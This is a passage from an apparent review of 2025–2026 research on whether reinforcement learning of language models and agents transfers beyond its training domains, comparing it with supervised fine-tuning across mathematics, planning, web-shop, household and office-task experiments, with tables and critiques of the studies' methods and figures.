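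Individual models varied widely around those averages. Out-of-domain changes ranged from −27.9 to +24.3 points, with six models improving. Eight of the 18 scored lower than their starting models even in their own training domain, which suggests that something other than narrow RL affected several of the results, such as a mismatch between a model and the way the tests prompted it.

In a cleaner, controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate long reasoning. They trained a separate copy on each of the three domains, using GRPO and 40,000 problems from that domain. None of the models improved significantly out of domain. The mathematics model gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost an average of 1.81 elsewhere, weighted by the number of problems. It got better at code but worse at the knowledge-intensive subjects.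 The model trained on knowledge-intensive problems improved at mathematics but got worse on the benchmarks from its own domain. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that mathematics and code share a step-by-step structure, whereas a legal question and a medical one may have little in common beyond being hard to check.

They also describe the weak generalisation as consistent across setups, but one of their results goes against this. When they ran the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct instead, it gained 6.47 points in-domain and a statistically significant 1.41 points out-of-domain. The gap between the in-domain and out-of-domain gains was about five points across setups. In the main experiment, that gap grew during training and then levelled off.

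The most extreme result comes from *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026), which used ten domains from a planning competition, including stacking blocks, parking cars and running a ferry. A formal description of each domain lists the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, is given this description and a goal and writes a plan, which a program checks.

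A model trained with three passes of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 32,000 examples produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the same ten domains. A version trained with one pass of SFT and one of reinforcement learning reached 78.1%. Every version scored 0% on 500 problems from two domains absent from training. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because even with a true success rate of 1%, the chance of 500 failures in a row would be below 1%. The plans used correct syntax and mostly met each action's requirements, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

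The training didn't transfer to the two new domains, but the model may not have lost any ability there. Belcamino and colleagues don't report how it did in those domains before training, and it probably scored close to zero then too. They had to begin with SFT because the original model earned almost no reward even in the training domains. The experiment is also a weak test of RL, because the researchers used one small model, ran each version once, and gave GRPO only three attempts per problem to compare.

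The SFT models were also sensitive to surface form. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names of actions and objects in both training and testing, the average score fell from 82.9% to 71.4%, and the score in one domain fell from 98% to zero. Removing time stamps and brackets from the plans cut the SFT score to 72.2%, while the RL version reached 78.1% with the same stripped format. Rewarding any plan that worked, regardless of format, seems to have made the model less dependent on format within the training domains.

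### Five environments for agents

Xi and colleagues ran the fullest set of tests on agents. They used WebShop, ALFWorld (a household simulator), SearchQA (a quiz environment), TextCraft (where the agent crafts Minecraft items) and BabyAI (where it moves around a grid following instructions such as "go to the yellow ball"). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and averaged the results of eight attempts at each test task.

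Within a single environment, skills learned on easy tasks carried over well to hard ones. RL on easy WebShop requests raised the 7B model's score on hard requests from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached when trained on the hard requests themselves. In ALFWorld, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard tasks from 21.4 to 89.7. Transfer was weaker in SearchQA, where the score on hard questions rose from 10.4 to 21.1, compared with 27.0 after training on hard questions. Learning how a shop's search box works helps with every request in that shop, but a hard quiz question may need a fact or a chain of searches that no easy question required.

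Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards. By their overall scores, this order did best in five of ten cases (two models, each in five environments). In the other five, training on only the easy tasks, only the hard tasks or a mixture of both did better.

Moving to a different environment helped far less. The table shows the 7B model's scores, with the environment used for training in bold.

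| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.13 |
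| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.23 |

Training in WebShop added 57.9 points there and an average of 4.75 in the other four environments. Across all five training environments, the average gain was 41.5 points in-domain and 3.4 elsewhere. For the 3B model, it was 50.7 points in-domain and 3.3 elsewhere. Fifteen of the 20 out-of-domain changes in the table are positive, but more than 60% of the total gain comes from the BabyAI column. The test sets contain between 90 and 400 tasks, so a change of two or three points could easily be noise.

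Xi and colleagues explain these results by the environments' interfaces and the prior knowledge they require. SearchQA and WebShop both reward good searching, and training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. In one example, the original model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got a page of irrelevant products, while the trained model searched for the key details. TextCraft and BabyAI require little background knowledge, so almost any training improves performance in them. ALFWorld and SearchQA accept only exact commands or answers and give little feedback on mistakes, which makes them hard for agents trained in other environments. An agent trained in ALFWorld and then tested in SearchQA got stuck repeating nearly identical searches.

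Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent comes to rely on this list and then struggles in WebShop, which doesn't provide one. But the same training, with the same list, raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so reliance on the list can't be the full explanation. Training in BabyAI without the list would test its effect directly.

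They then trained the 7B model in one environment followed by another, for all 20 possible ordered pairs. The second round of training lowered performance in the first environment by only about two points on average. Performance in TextCraft was the most fragile, dropping from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the model did worse in the second environment than it did when trained there alone, and the average difference across all pairs was a drop of 2.3 points. These results don't really support the paper's claim that performance in the second environment matches or exceeds what training there alone achieves. Training in one environment therefore didn't raise the agent's final performance in the next, though it might still have made learning faster.

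These pairs also show that RL preserves some skills better than others. An agent trained in WebShop and then in BabyAI kept its WebShop score (86.4). An agent trained in TextCraft and then in BabyAI fell from 38.3 to 23.0 in WebShop, where it had never trained. The order of training also mattered. An agent trained in BabyAI and then in SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, compared with 25.0 for the reverse order.

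Finally, Xi and colleagues trained on all five environments, either one after another or mixed together, and got similar results both ways. This is useful to someone who wants one agent for those five environments. But they held out no environment for testing in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether mixing helps in a new one.

### Is it RL or the data?

None of the experiments on changed rules or mathematics shows that the RL algorithm itself causes the advantage over SFT. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that the advantage comes from the choice of training examples. GRPO automatically skips tasks on which every attempt fails, whereas SFT trains on them too.

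Researchers tested supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on two models that read images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. The models had to name the object in a photograph or locate an object from a description. The researchers sorted the training examples by how many of eight attempts the model got right. SFT on only the examples where all eight attempts failed raised the 7B model's score by 7.1 points on ordinary photographs, but lowered it by 14.1 points on drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the same objects. SFT on examples of medium difficulty raised the score on photographs slightly more, and also raised the score on the artistic versions by 1.4 points.

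Next they removed the hard examples from the full training set and ran SFT on the rest. Averaged over four out-of-domain tests, the 7B model scored 57.6 with ordinary SFT, 59.5 with GRPO and 61.1 with filtered SFT. (The paper prints 62.1 for filtered SFT, but its four scores average 61.1.) Filtered SFT also trained several times faster than GRPO. Putting back hard examples equal to 5% of the total lowered the score on artistic images by 3.7 points. These examples caused unusually large updates to the model, which may be why so few of them lowered the score so much.

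This is good evidence that standard SFT is a weak baseline for RL, at least in these two visual tasks. The result may not extend to hard problems with long worked solutions, where the model could learn a new method from the solution.

RL and SFT also differ in how much data they use. In the mathematics experiment of Huan and colleagues, RL ran for 140 steps with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, or about 1.1 million attempts. SFT went through its 47,000 solutions one and a half times, or about 70,000 readings. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) evened out this difference on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. SFT generalised much better when it was given as many correct solutions as RL had produced. It generalised as well as RL when it was given as many solutions as RL had made attempts, and better than RL when the solutions came from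 a careful mix of sources.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that Chu and colleagues ran SFT without long worked reasoning, and that Huan and colleagues ran it only briefly. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), likewise suggests that poor SFT generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of the method. The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" now looks too strong. RL does seem to avoid some common training mistakes by default, which is a practical advantage, but careful SFT can avoid them too.

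### Why both conclusions can be right

The claim that RL transfers weakly compares a model's performance before and after RL. The claim that RL generalises better than SFT instead compares two trained models, so it is true whenever SFT harms performance in other domains more than RL does, even if RL brings no improvement.

Lu and colleagues report the out-of-domain results of their image experiments relative to ordinary SFT, and GRPO scores 1.9 points higher with the 7B model. Before either kind of training, that model averaged 59.1 on the four out-of-domain tests. GRPO raised the average by 0.4 points and SFT lowered it by 1.5, so most of GRPO's lead came from SFT's decline. On the artistic images, GRPO beat SFT even though it left the model 5.9 points worse than before training.

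The table presents the main results this way. The scores come from different tests, so only the signs and rough proportions are comparable between rows.

| Experiment | What is new in the test | RL, in-domain | RL, elsewhere | SFT, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, navigation as text | Names of the moves | not compared here | +11.0 | −79.5 |
| Huan and colleagues, tasks that need little reasoning | Subject | +26.1 | +7.5 | −24.6 |
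| Lu and colleagues, 7B model | Kind of image or description | +8.7 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, 1.5B model, mathematics | Subject | +3.1 | −1.8 | not tested |
| Xi and colleagues, 7B model | Environment | +41.5 | +3.4 | not tested |

Some of the remaining disagreement is due to how far the test tasks are from the training tasks. A new card rule in the prompt requires the model to keep following instructions, which it could already do to some extent, while a household simulator with its own commands requires knowledge that the model can't get from training on shopping tasks. RL gains carried over almost fully when the difficulty changed, but only in small part when the environment was new. This fits the idea that RL mostly strengthens behaviour the model already has, since the behaviour that works on an easy shopping request usually works on a hard one.

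The starting model matters too. Huan and colleagues began with a model without instruction training, so it could gain a lot from learning to work step by step and finish with a clear answer. Hu and colleagues' model had learned those habits from DeepSeek's solutions before RL began, so RL probably had less of general value to add. In both studies, though, RL on mathematics helped with code.

### What small models can show about large ones

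All the controlled experiments here use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most use some version of Qwen. Small open models suit this research well because the researcher knows the starting point, chooses the training data and can repeat the run with one thing changed. Experiments on them can establish that a high in-domain score can occur without any transfer, and that SFT can severely damage abilities that RL preserves. They are also useful for testing explanations, such as the effect of hard examples.

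These experiments are a poor basis for predicting how much a frontier model will gain outside its training domains. Small changes in the setup can reverse a result. BabyAI training made a 7B model worse at WebShop but a 3B model better, and mathematics training hurt a small Qwen model out of domain but helped a small Llama model. Because results reverse even among models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they are not a reliable guide to far larger models. Hu and colleagues compared sizes within model families and found that in-domain gains grew more with size than out-of-domain gains did. But their largest models had 32 billion parameters, and those families also differed in their training.

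Variety is probably the bigger difference. These experiments train in one domain, or at most ten, whereas large runs now use around a million environments, according to Lambert. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that general planning ability might appear only with far more varied domains than they had. If so, their result of zero, which came from a small model trained on ten domains, may not apply to large runs. It would still be a fair warning to a company that plans to train a small agent on one narrow task and then use it for something else.

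The finding that new tasks of the same kind are easier than new environments seems more likely to hold at larger scale than the exact size of the results. Scoring a frontier model just before and just after RL, in domains that its training did not include, would test this. But when a model has trained in a million environments, such a domain may be hard to find, or to prove absent from the training.

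## Experiments that change what the model is trained on

Training an agent in one environment usually does little to improve its performance in others, so researchers have tried changing the training tasks. They have picked the training environment more carefully, added irrelevant text to what the agent reads, mixed subjects, and generated thousands of new environments. Several of these changes help, though sometimes only by reducing how much performance drops on unfamiliar tasks.

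### Choosing one environment out of four

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. They used WebShop, the ALFWorld household, Sokoban (a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box across a grid to a target without getting it stuck) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory where the agent carries out experiments).

The original model hardly ever succeeded in SciWorld, and RL didn't change that. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second copy with SFT before RL, using expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained this copy with RL for 150 steps in each environment, repeated every run three times and averaged the last four saved versions. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the training environment in bold.

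| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** | −2.2 |

RL lowered every score outside the training environment. SciWorld success was 18.0% before RL, 13.0% after training in Sokoban and 10.0% after training in ALFWorld. Sokoban training lowered the score less, which the paper's abstract describes as stronger generalisation from an abstract puzzle than from a realistic household. The smaller loss matters to a developer who wants to add one skill without losing others, but it doesn't mean that practice at Sokoban makes an agent better in a laboratory.

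(The WebShop score after ALFWorld training is 30.5 in three of the paper's tables and 17.8 in a fourth. The lower figure looks like a copying slip, because it also appears in the paper as the result of a different experiment.)

Liu and colleagues explain the ranking by two properties of the environments. The first is information richness, or how much the agent has to read at each step. They measure it by the average length of an observation, which is about 3,100 characters in Sokoban and WebShop, 2,900 in SciWorld and 1,600 in ALFWorld. The second is planning complexity, or how hard it is to put together a sequence of actions that works. They measure it by the average length of 128 runs in each environment, counting every failed run as the maximum of 50 steps. Sokoban averages 44.0 steps, SciWorld 43.5, ALFWorld 42.0 and WebShop 33.9. Sokoban and SciWorld are fairly high on both measures,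 and agents trained in them lost the least performance in other environments.

Four environments are too few to establish this. There are 24 ways to rank four things, so a property with no bearing on transfer has a one-in-24 chance of giving the right order. Researchers who consider enough properties will probably find one that fits. Neither richness nor planning complexity gives the right order on its own. Liu and colleagues also rate ALFWorld's planning complexity "medium" and SciWorld's "high" based on a difference of 1.5 steps. They call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

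An agent seems to lose more elsewhere when it learns more in its training environment, but this doesn't fully explain the differences in loss. Training raised the in-domain score least in SciWorld (by 20.2 points) and most in ALFWorld (by 60.6). Liu and colleagues tested the explanation by training for longer. In SciWorld, this nearly doubled the loss elsewhere, from 2.2 to 4.0 points. But after 300 steps in Sokoban, the in-domain gain was 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's, while the average loss elsewhere was 4.7 points, less than ALFWorld's 6.7. The longer Sokoban run also left SciWorld success at 9.7%, slightly below the 10.0% after ALFWorld training, which reverses the comparison in the abstract.

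### Adding irrelevant text to what the agent sees

Information richness is easy to change without changing the task. In about half of the training attempts, Liu and colleagues added text irrelevant to the goal to the observations, such as a remark that the wall is blue, but kept the permitted actions and the grader the same. They did this with both the warmed-up model and the model without warm-up, which had only had 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The table averages the success rates in the environments not used for training. It leaves out SciWorld for the model without warm-up, which almost never succeeded there.

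| Starting model | Trained in | Before RL | After RL | After RL with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without warm-up | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Without warm-up | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| Without warm-up | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Warmed up | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Warmed up | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Warmed up | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The added text helped in all six cases, recovering nearly all of the loss when the warmed-up model trained in WebShop and 17% to 43% in the other five. In-domain gains changed by no more than four points. Of the 15 scores behind these averages, 11 rose, but only one ended above its level before RL.

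The paper reports these effects as relative changes, and some of its figures are wrong. For ALFWorld training without warm-up, it gives +32.6% in a table and +7.0% in the text, but its success rates imply about +20%.

This is better evidence than the ranking of environments, because only the observations changed, but it doesn't quite establish that richness is what matters. The added text varies and is always irrelevant, so the agent may be learning to ignore distractions, which long observations full of useful details might not teach. Liu and colleagues also suggest placing a monitor that displays a WebShop page in the ALFWorld house. An agent trained that way would already have read text from the test environment, so its WebShop score would no longer measure transfer alone.

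Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, found that an agent's success depended much more sharply on what it sees. They used SFT, so their results are only indirect evidence about RL. Their agent carries out 16 operations on tables, such as sorting and filtering. A full view shows the contents of every table produced so far, and a compact view shows only those needed for the next operation. The researchers trained three copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the compact view. Each copy completed all 50 test tasks in the compact view and none of the same 50 in the full view. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the compact view completed 49 in the compact view and none in the full view, while a copy of that model trained on the full view completed all 50 in both.

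The compact view gives the agent a strong hint by showing only the table that matters next. To remove the hint, Nie and colleagues trained three more copies of the small model on a view that showed the two most recent tables, whether or not the agent needed them. These copies completed 38 to 44 tasks in that view but still only 2 in the full view.

As in Liu and colleagues' results, an agent accustomed to tidy observations coped badly with cluttered ones. Training on both kinds doesn't always fix this. In a pilot with ten test tasks, a model trained half on full views and half on compact ones completed one task in the full view, while a model trained only on full views completed eight. However, in the laboratory simulator that Liu and colleagues used, a 27-billion-parameter model trained on compact observations got better at choosing the next action in both views, so the failure isn't universal.

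### Warm-up and step-by-step reasoning

Liu and colleagues compared starting models with and without an SFT warm-up to test how SFT affects what the model forgets during later RL. The warm-up reduced forgetting in the environments it covered. After RL in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 without the warm-up, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 with it. This happened even though the warm-up's WebShop examples were the model's own runs, including failures, and so taught it little that was new.

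The warm-up left out Sokoban, and performance there became more likely to drop during later RL. After RL in WebShop, the Sokoban score rose slightly from 12.5 to 12.8 without the warm-up but fell from 14.1 to 9.0 with it. RL in ALFWorld produced the same pattern. If this holds more widely, a developer who doesn't know what an agent will face should make the warm-up as broad as possible. So far, the evidence comes from only one environment that the warm-up left out.

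Liu and colleagues also compared agents that wrote out their reasoning before each action with agents that gave only the action. Reasoning made little difference to some in-domain scores, such as that of the ALFWorld agent trained without warm-up, which reached 73.0% with reasoning and 77.0% without it. The difference could be much larger out of domain. After ALFWorld training, the warmed-up model succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Most other out-of-domain scores fell when reasoning was off, although three of the five Sokoban scores rose.

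A plausible explanation is that an agent trained to act without reasoning learns reflexes that suit one environment. But the agent was also tested without reasoning, so some of the drop may come from having no chance to think about an unfamiliar task. Testing each agent with and without reasoning would separate the two effects.

### Mixing subjects

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and "simulation", where the model works out what a program would do without running it. For a controlled comparison, they drew 3,000 problems from each domain and trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on either the problems from a single domain or all 18,000.

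The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from other domains. They improved much less at logic, simulation and tables unless they were trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science before RL, so training in almost any subject could bring out abilities they already had. This would also explain why scores on easier benchmarks, such as HumanEval, gained more from training in other domains than scores on the hardest ones did. The researchers didn't vary the earlier training, so this remains a hypothesis.

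Training on all six domains generally matched or beat training on the target domain alone, so the domains interfered little with each other. The measured transfer is probably a little too high, because Cheng and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best average score on test tasks from all the domains. This favours versions that happen to transfer well.

They then trained larger-scale models on the full collection. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3 on 17 benchmarks, compared with 35.4 for the best comparable open model. Most of those benchmarks belong to the six training domains. On the two that do not, IFEval (following instructions) and LiveBench (a varied set of tasks), the model scored 35.8 and 18.6, below the 39.6 and 19.8 of General Reasoner, a model trained mainly on science and mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter version led its rivals on both, though by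 only 0.2 points on IFEval. So mixing clearly produces a model that is good at more things, but the evidence that it helps with subjects outside the mixture is weaker. (The mixed training by Xi and colleagues doesn't settle this either, since it held out no environment.)

Training on harder problems can also narrow transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on difficult mathematics problems instead of the full range, its score on the AIME competition rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 82.3 to 73.1. On two harder tests outside mathematics, its score fell by 0.4 points on one and rose by 3.5 on the other. The drop on HumanEval is a reason to be cautious about choosing training tasks mainly for their difficulty, an approach that the results on planning complexity might suggest.

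### How transfer grows with the number of environments

Several projects in 2026 tested the effect of the number of environments more directly. *Agent-World* (2026) reports training with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 generated environments and testing on four outside benchmarks that involve tools. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the gain coming from the first 500 environments. The score on one benchmark, for web search, rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which accounts for about half of the average gain.

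*EnvFactory* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 50, 75 and 85 environments, and also found that scores on a test of tool use rose with diminishing returns. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller second gain is unsurprising.

Curves like these are hard to interpret if more environments also mean more training. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) partly avoids this by giving the more varied training set fewer problems. One Llama-3.1-8B model was trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, and another on 20,000 synthetic problems split among four kinds of task, including working out a program's input from its output. The second model did better on mathematics, which was in neither training set. Variety may be the reason, but the synthetic problems also differed from the contest problems in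 other ways.

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work from images, using a pool of 200 environments. When they increased the number of environments but held the total computing budget fixed, the steady improvement disappeared and scores sometimes fell. They then selected 30 environments that together required a broad set of skills, avoiding pairs that overlapped or whose training updates pulled the model in opposite directions. On held-out environments that take several turns, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.5 before training, 8.3 after training on all 200, 7.1 after training on 30 chosen at random within categories, and 12.2 after training on the selected 30. An 8-billion-parameter model also did best with the selected set.

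A fixed budget gives each of 200 environments little training, so a larger budget might favour the full pool. The harm from conflict between environments also depends on how the tasks are presented. Compared with training a separate model for each environment, mixed training lowered the average score by 10.7% when the agent saw images and by only 1.3% when it got the same information as text. Conflict between environments may therefore lower scores only slightly for the mostly text-based agents in the other studies.

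### Environments built from solved problems

Generating thousands of environments is of little use if their graders are unreliable. In the Alibaba project *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) address this by first solving a mathematical problem. A language model then turns the problem into a story with tools, and the solution determines the grading.

In one of their environments, the agent restocks three machine parts over six days. It sees a demand forecast that may be misleading, and it can use a turn to look up the true demand for one part. All orders share one truck, and unsold stock takes up space the next day. The reward compares the agent's profit with two known values:

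reward = (agent's result − default result) ÷ (best possible result − default result)

The reward cannot go below 0 or above 1. The default policy acts as if the forecast is correct and earns 22.74, while the best plan earns 45.01. An agent that earns 35 therefore gets a reward of 0.55.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about 2,200 environments from three families: inventory, delivery routes and bargaining. They tested it on new environments from those families and from eight others.

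| Test environments | Average gain in reward |
|---|---|
| Same three families | +0.56 |
| Three other families that plan under a shared budget | +0.63 |
| Two families about when to stop searching or choosing | +0.24 |
| Three families with a limit on look-ups | +0.16 |

The model improved more on the other budget problems than on the training families. The mathematics differs, but in each problem the agent has to uncover hidden numbers and then spend a limited budget over several periods. The original model could already do the mathematics. On five families it scored 0.96 when the whole problem was written out, 0.23 when it had all the numbers but had to act step by step, and 0.20 when it also had to look them up. Training raised the last score to 0.82. In one case, the original model spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three of seven periods, while the trained model planned all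 seven before it began. The trained model seems to have learned a general habit of looking up information first and then planning ahead, which helped less where look-ups were scarce or the decisions were of a different kind.

Outside the generated environments, the trained model's average on ten parts of a function-calling benchmark rose from 61.3 to 64.1, and its score on 20 travel-planning tasks rose from 0.70 to 0.79. The largest relative gain was in a simulation of running online shops for a year, where the average final balance over five runs rose from 54,294 to 182,844. The simulation and the training method have the same main authors, and keeping a shop in business is fairly similar to managing an inventory.

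The comparison with *EnvScaler* is more useful for judging variety. *EnvScaler* (2026) generates environments as programs with tools, then writes checks for them. It reports gains on outside benchmarks for smaller models. Shen and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 2,200 of its tasks, drawn from 51 programs, for the same number of steps. Travel planning improved to 0.75, the function-calling average fell to 58.6, and the shop balance hardly changed. Training on three families of problem thus transferred better than training on 51 programs, which counts against using the number of environments to measure useful variety. But Shen and colleagues invented one of the two methods they compared, and they report one training run of it.

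### From office work to software engineering

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested transfer between less similar tasks. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in showing that such data has broad benefits. Their 363 training tasks cover 27 categories of office work with spreadsheets, documents, calendars, browsers and command lines, but no software engineering. A successful run typically takes 30 to 40 turns.

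The starting model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, rarely solved these tasks. Mehta and colleagues therefore began with SFT on 3,000 high-scoring runs by another open model, Kimi K2.6, and then used RL on the same tasks. The reward was the share of a task's criteria that the agent met. Agents that met less than half of the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using several different tools and ending the run normally.

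Mehta and colleagues also kept 40 tasks out of training, but they use these only to check that the training pipeline works. As with WebShop's held-out requests, these tasks have the same tools, templates and style of grader as the training tasks. They therefore base their claim on five outside benchmarks, whose tasks and graders they kept out of training.

| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
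|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | Office work, same environment | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in code repositories | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 |

All five outside scores rose, by an average of 5.4 points. Unlike most results in Liu and colleagues' experiments, these are gains over the starting model. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the most convincing, because the benchmark is far from office work and the model solved about 42 more of its 731 tasks, a rise of 5.8 points. The Toolathlon score rose most, but that benchmark is also the closest to the training tasks, which reused some of its tool interfaces. Mehta and colleagues had also looked at Toolathlon scores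 when choosing the starting model and the model to imitate. Terminal-Bench 2 also has some overlap with the training, which included command-line work.

The agent's behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro also changed. The share of runs in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The average number of lines of code it added fell from 416 to 112, and the share of its reading that repeated earlier reading fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. Mehta and colleagues saw similar differences in office tasks. When asked to catalogue a library, the original model made a partial list of 44 books, reread its own list and declared the job complete. The trained model confirmed that two views of the source data contained the same 347 authors before continuing.

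The examples are less informative than the counts. The researchers chose them mainly from tasks that the original model failed and the trained one solved, where the trained model's behaviour will usually look better. The counts cover all 731 tasks, and the reward had no term for running tests, so checking work seems to have carried over from office tasks to code.

It is unclear whether RL caused this. Kimi K2.6 may have checked its work carefully in the 3,000 example runs, in which case SFT could have taught the habit before RL began. Mehta and colleagues ran the full training once and tested the model only after both stages. Testing it after SFT alone would have shown how much RL added. Some of the gains may also have come from the effort reward making the agent give up less often. An earlier evaluation found that scores on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from 0% to 16.5%, which could be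 partly because more attempts reached a finished file.

The results Mehta and colleagues report come from a model that went through the 363 tasks once during RL. When they continued training for a second and third pass, the model's outputs became less varied, the training reward fell and performance got worse. They suspect overfitting and suggest that new kinds of task would help more than further passes over the old ones.

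## Stress tests of reported benchmark gains

Mehta and colleagues judged their agent on outside benchmarks because held-out tasks from the training environment are an easy test. Many papers report RL gains only on such held-out tasks, usually in mathematics. Since 2025, several groups have re-examined these gains to see how much comes from general skill and how much from memorised answers, better formatting or luck.

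### Training on the test set

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another copy, the "oracle", on the test set itself. Both copies then took the test. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the relative difference between their scores:

OPG = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) ÷ score after training on the test set

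On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.87% after RL on the test set and 91.72% after RL on the training set. Dividing the 0.15-point difference by 91.87 gives an OPG of 0.16%. The table shows the 7B model's results on GSM8K, two other sets of mathematics problems (MATH and DeepScaler) and a medical exam (HeadQA). The SFT figures for the training set come from copies of the model trained to imitate a teacher model's worked solutions.

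| Benchmark | Untrained | RL, training set | RL, test set | OPG, RL | SFT, training set | SFT, test set | OPG, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | 42.00 | 64.20 | 34.58% |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% | 75.36 | 79.04 | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% | 23.51 | 36.76 | 36.04% |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% | 35.52 | 52.24 | 32.01% |

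Training on the test questions with RL barely improved scores. The gap between models that had trained on those questions and models that had not also stayed below 1.6% with a second RL algorithm, with Llama-3-8B, on other medical and logic questions, and under different training and sampling settings. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish generalisation from simple pattern matching, because it makes little difference whether the model has seen the questions.

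But real learning of a general skill would also produce a near-zero gap. A pupil who has properly learned long division gains nothing from seeing the exam's long divisions in advance. The OPG would be near zero both for that pupil and for one who has learned a trick that works on every question in the book.

The oracle's score is also a poor upper bound. After five passes over the MATH test questions, with rewards based on the correct answers, the 7B model still got 26% of them wrong. GRPO provides no learning signal on questions where every attempt fails, so the model memorises answers slowly, and that alone could keep the gap small.

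The contrast with SFT is weaker than it looks, because most of the SFT models did worse than the untrained model. On MATH, SFT on the test set itself lowered the 7B score from 68.80 to 64.20. The large SFT gaps therefore mostly compare two damaged models. (For HeadQA, the score after SFT on the test set is identical to the untrained score at both model sizes, which may be a copying slip.)

RL on only a tenth of the HeadQA training set raised the 7B model's score from 52.24 to 72.94, most of the way to its final 75.20. A few hundred exam questions seem unlikely to have taught it that much medicine. It may have learned to reason before choosing an option, or just to give its choice in the expected form.

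### Distant problems and changed rules

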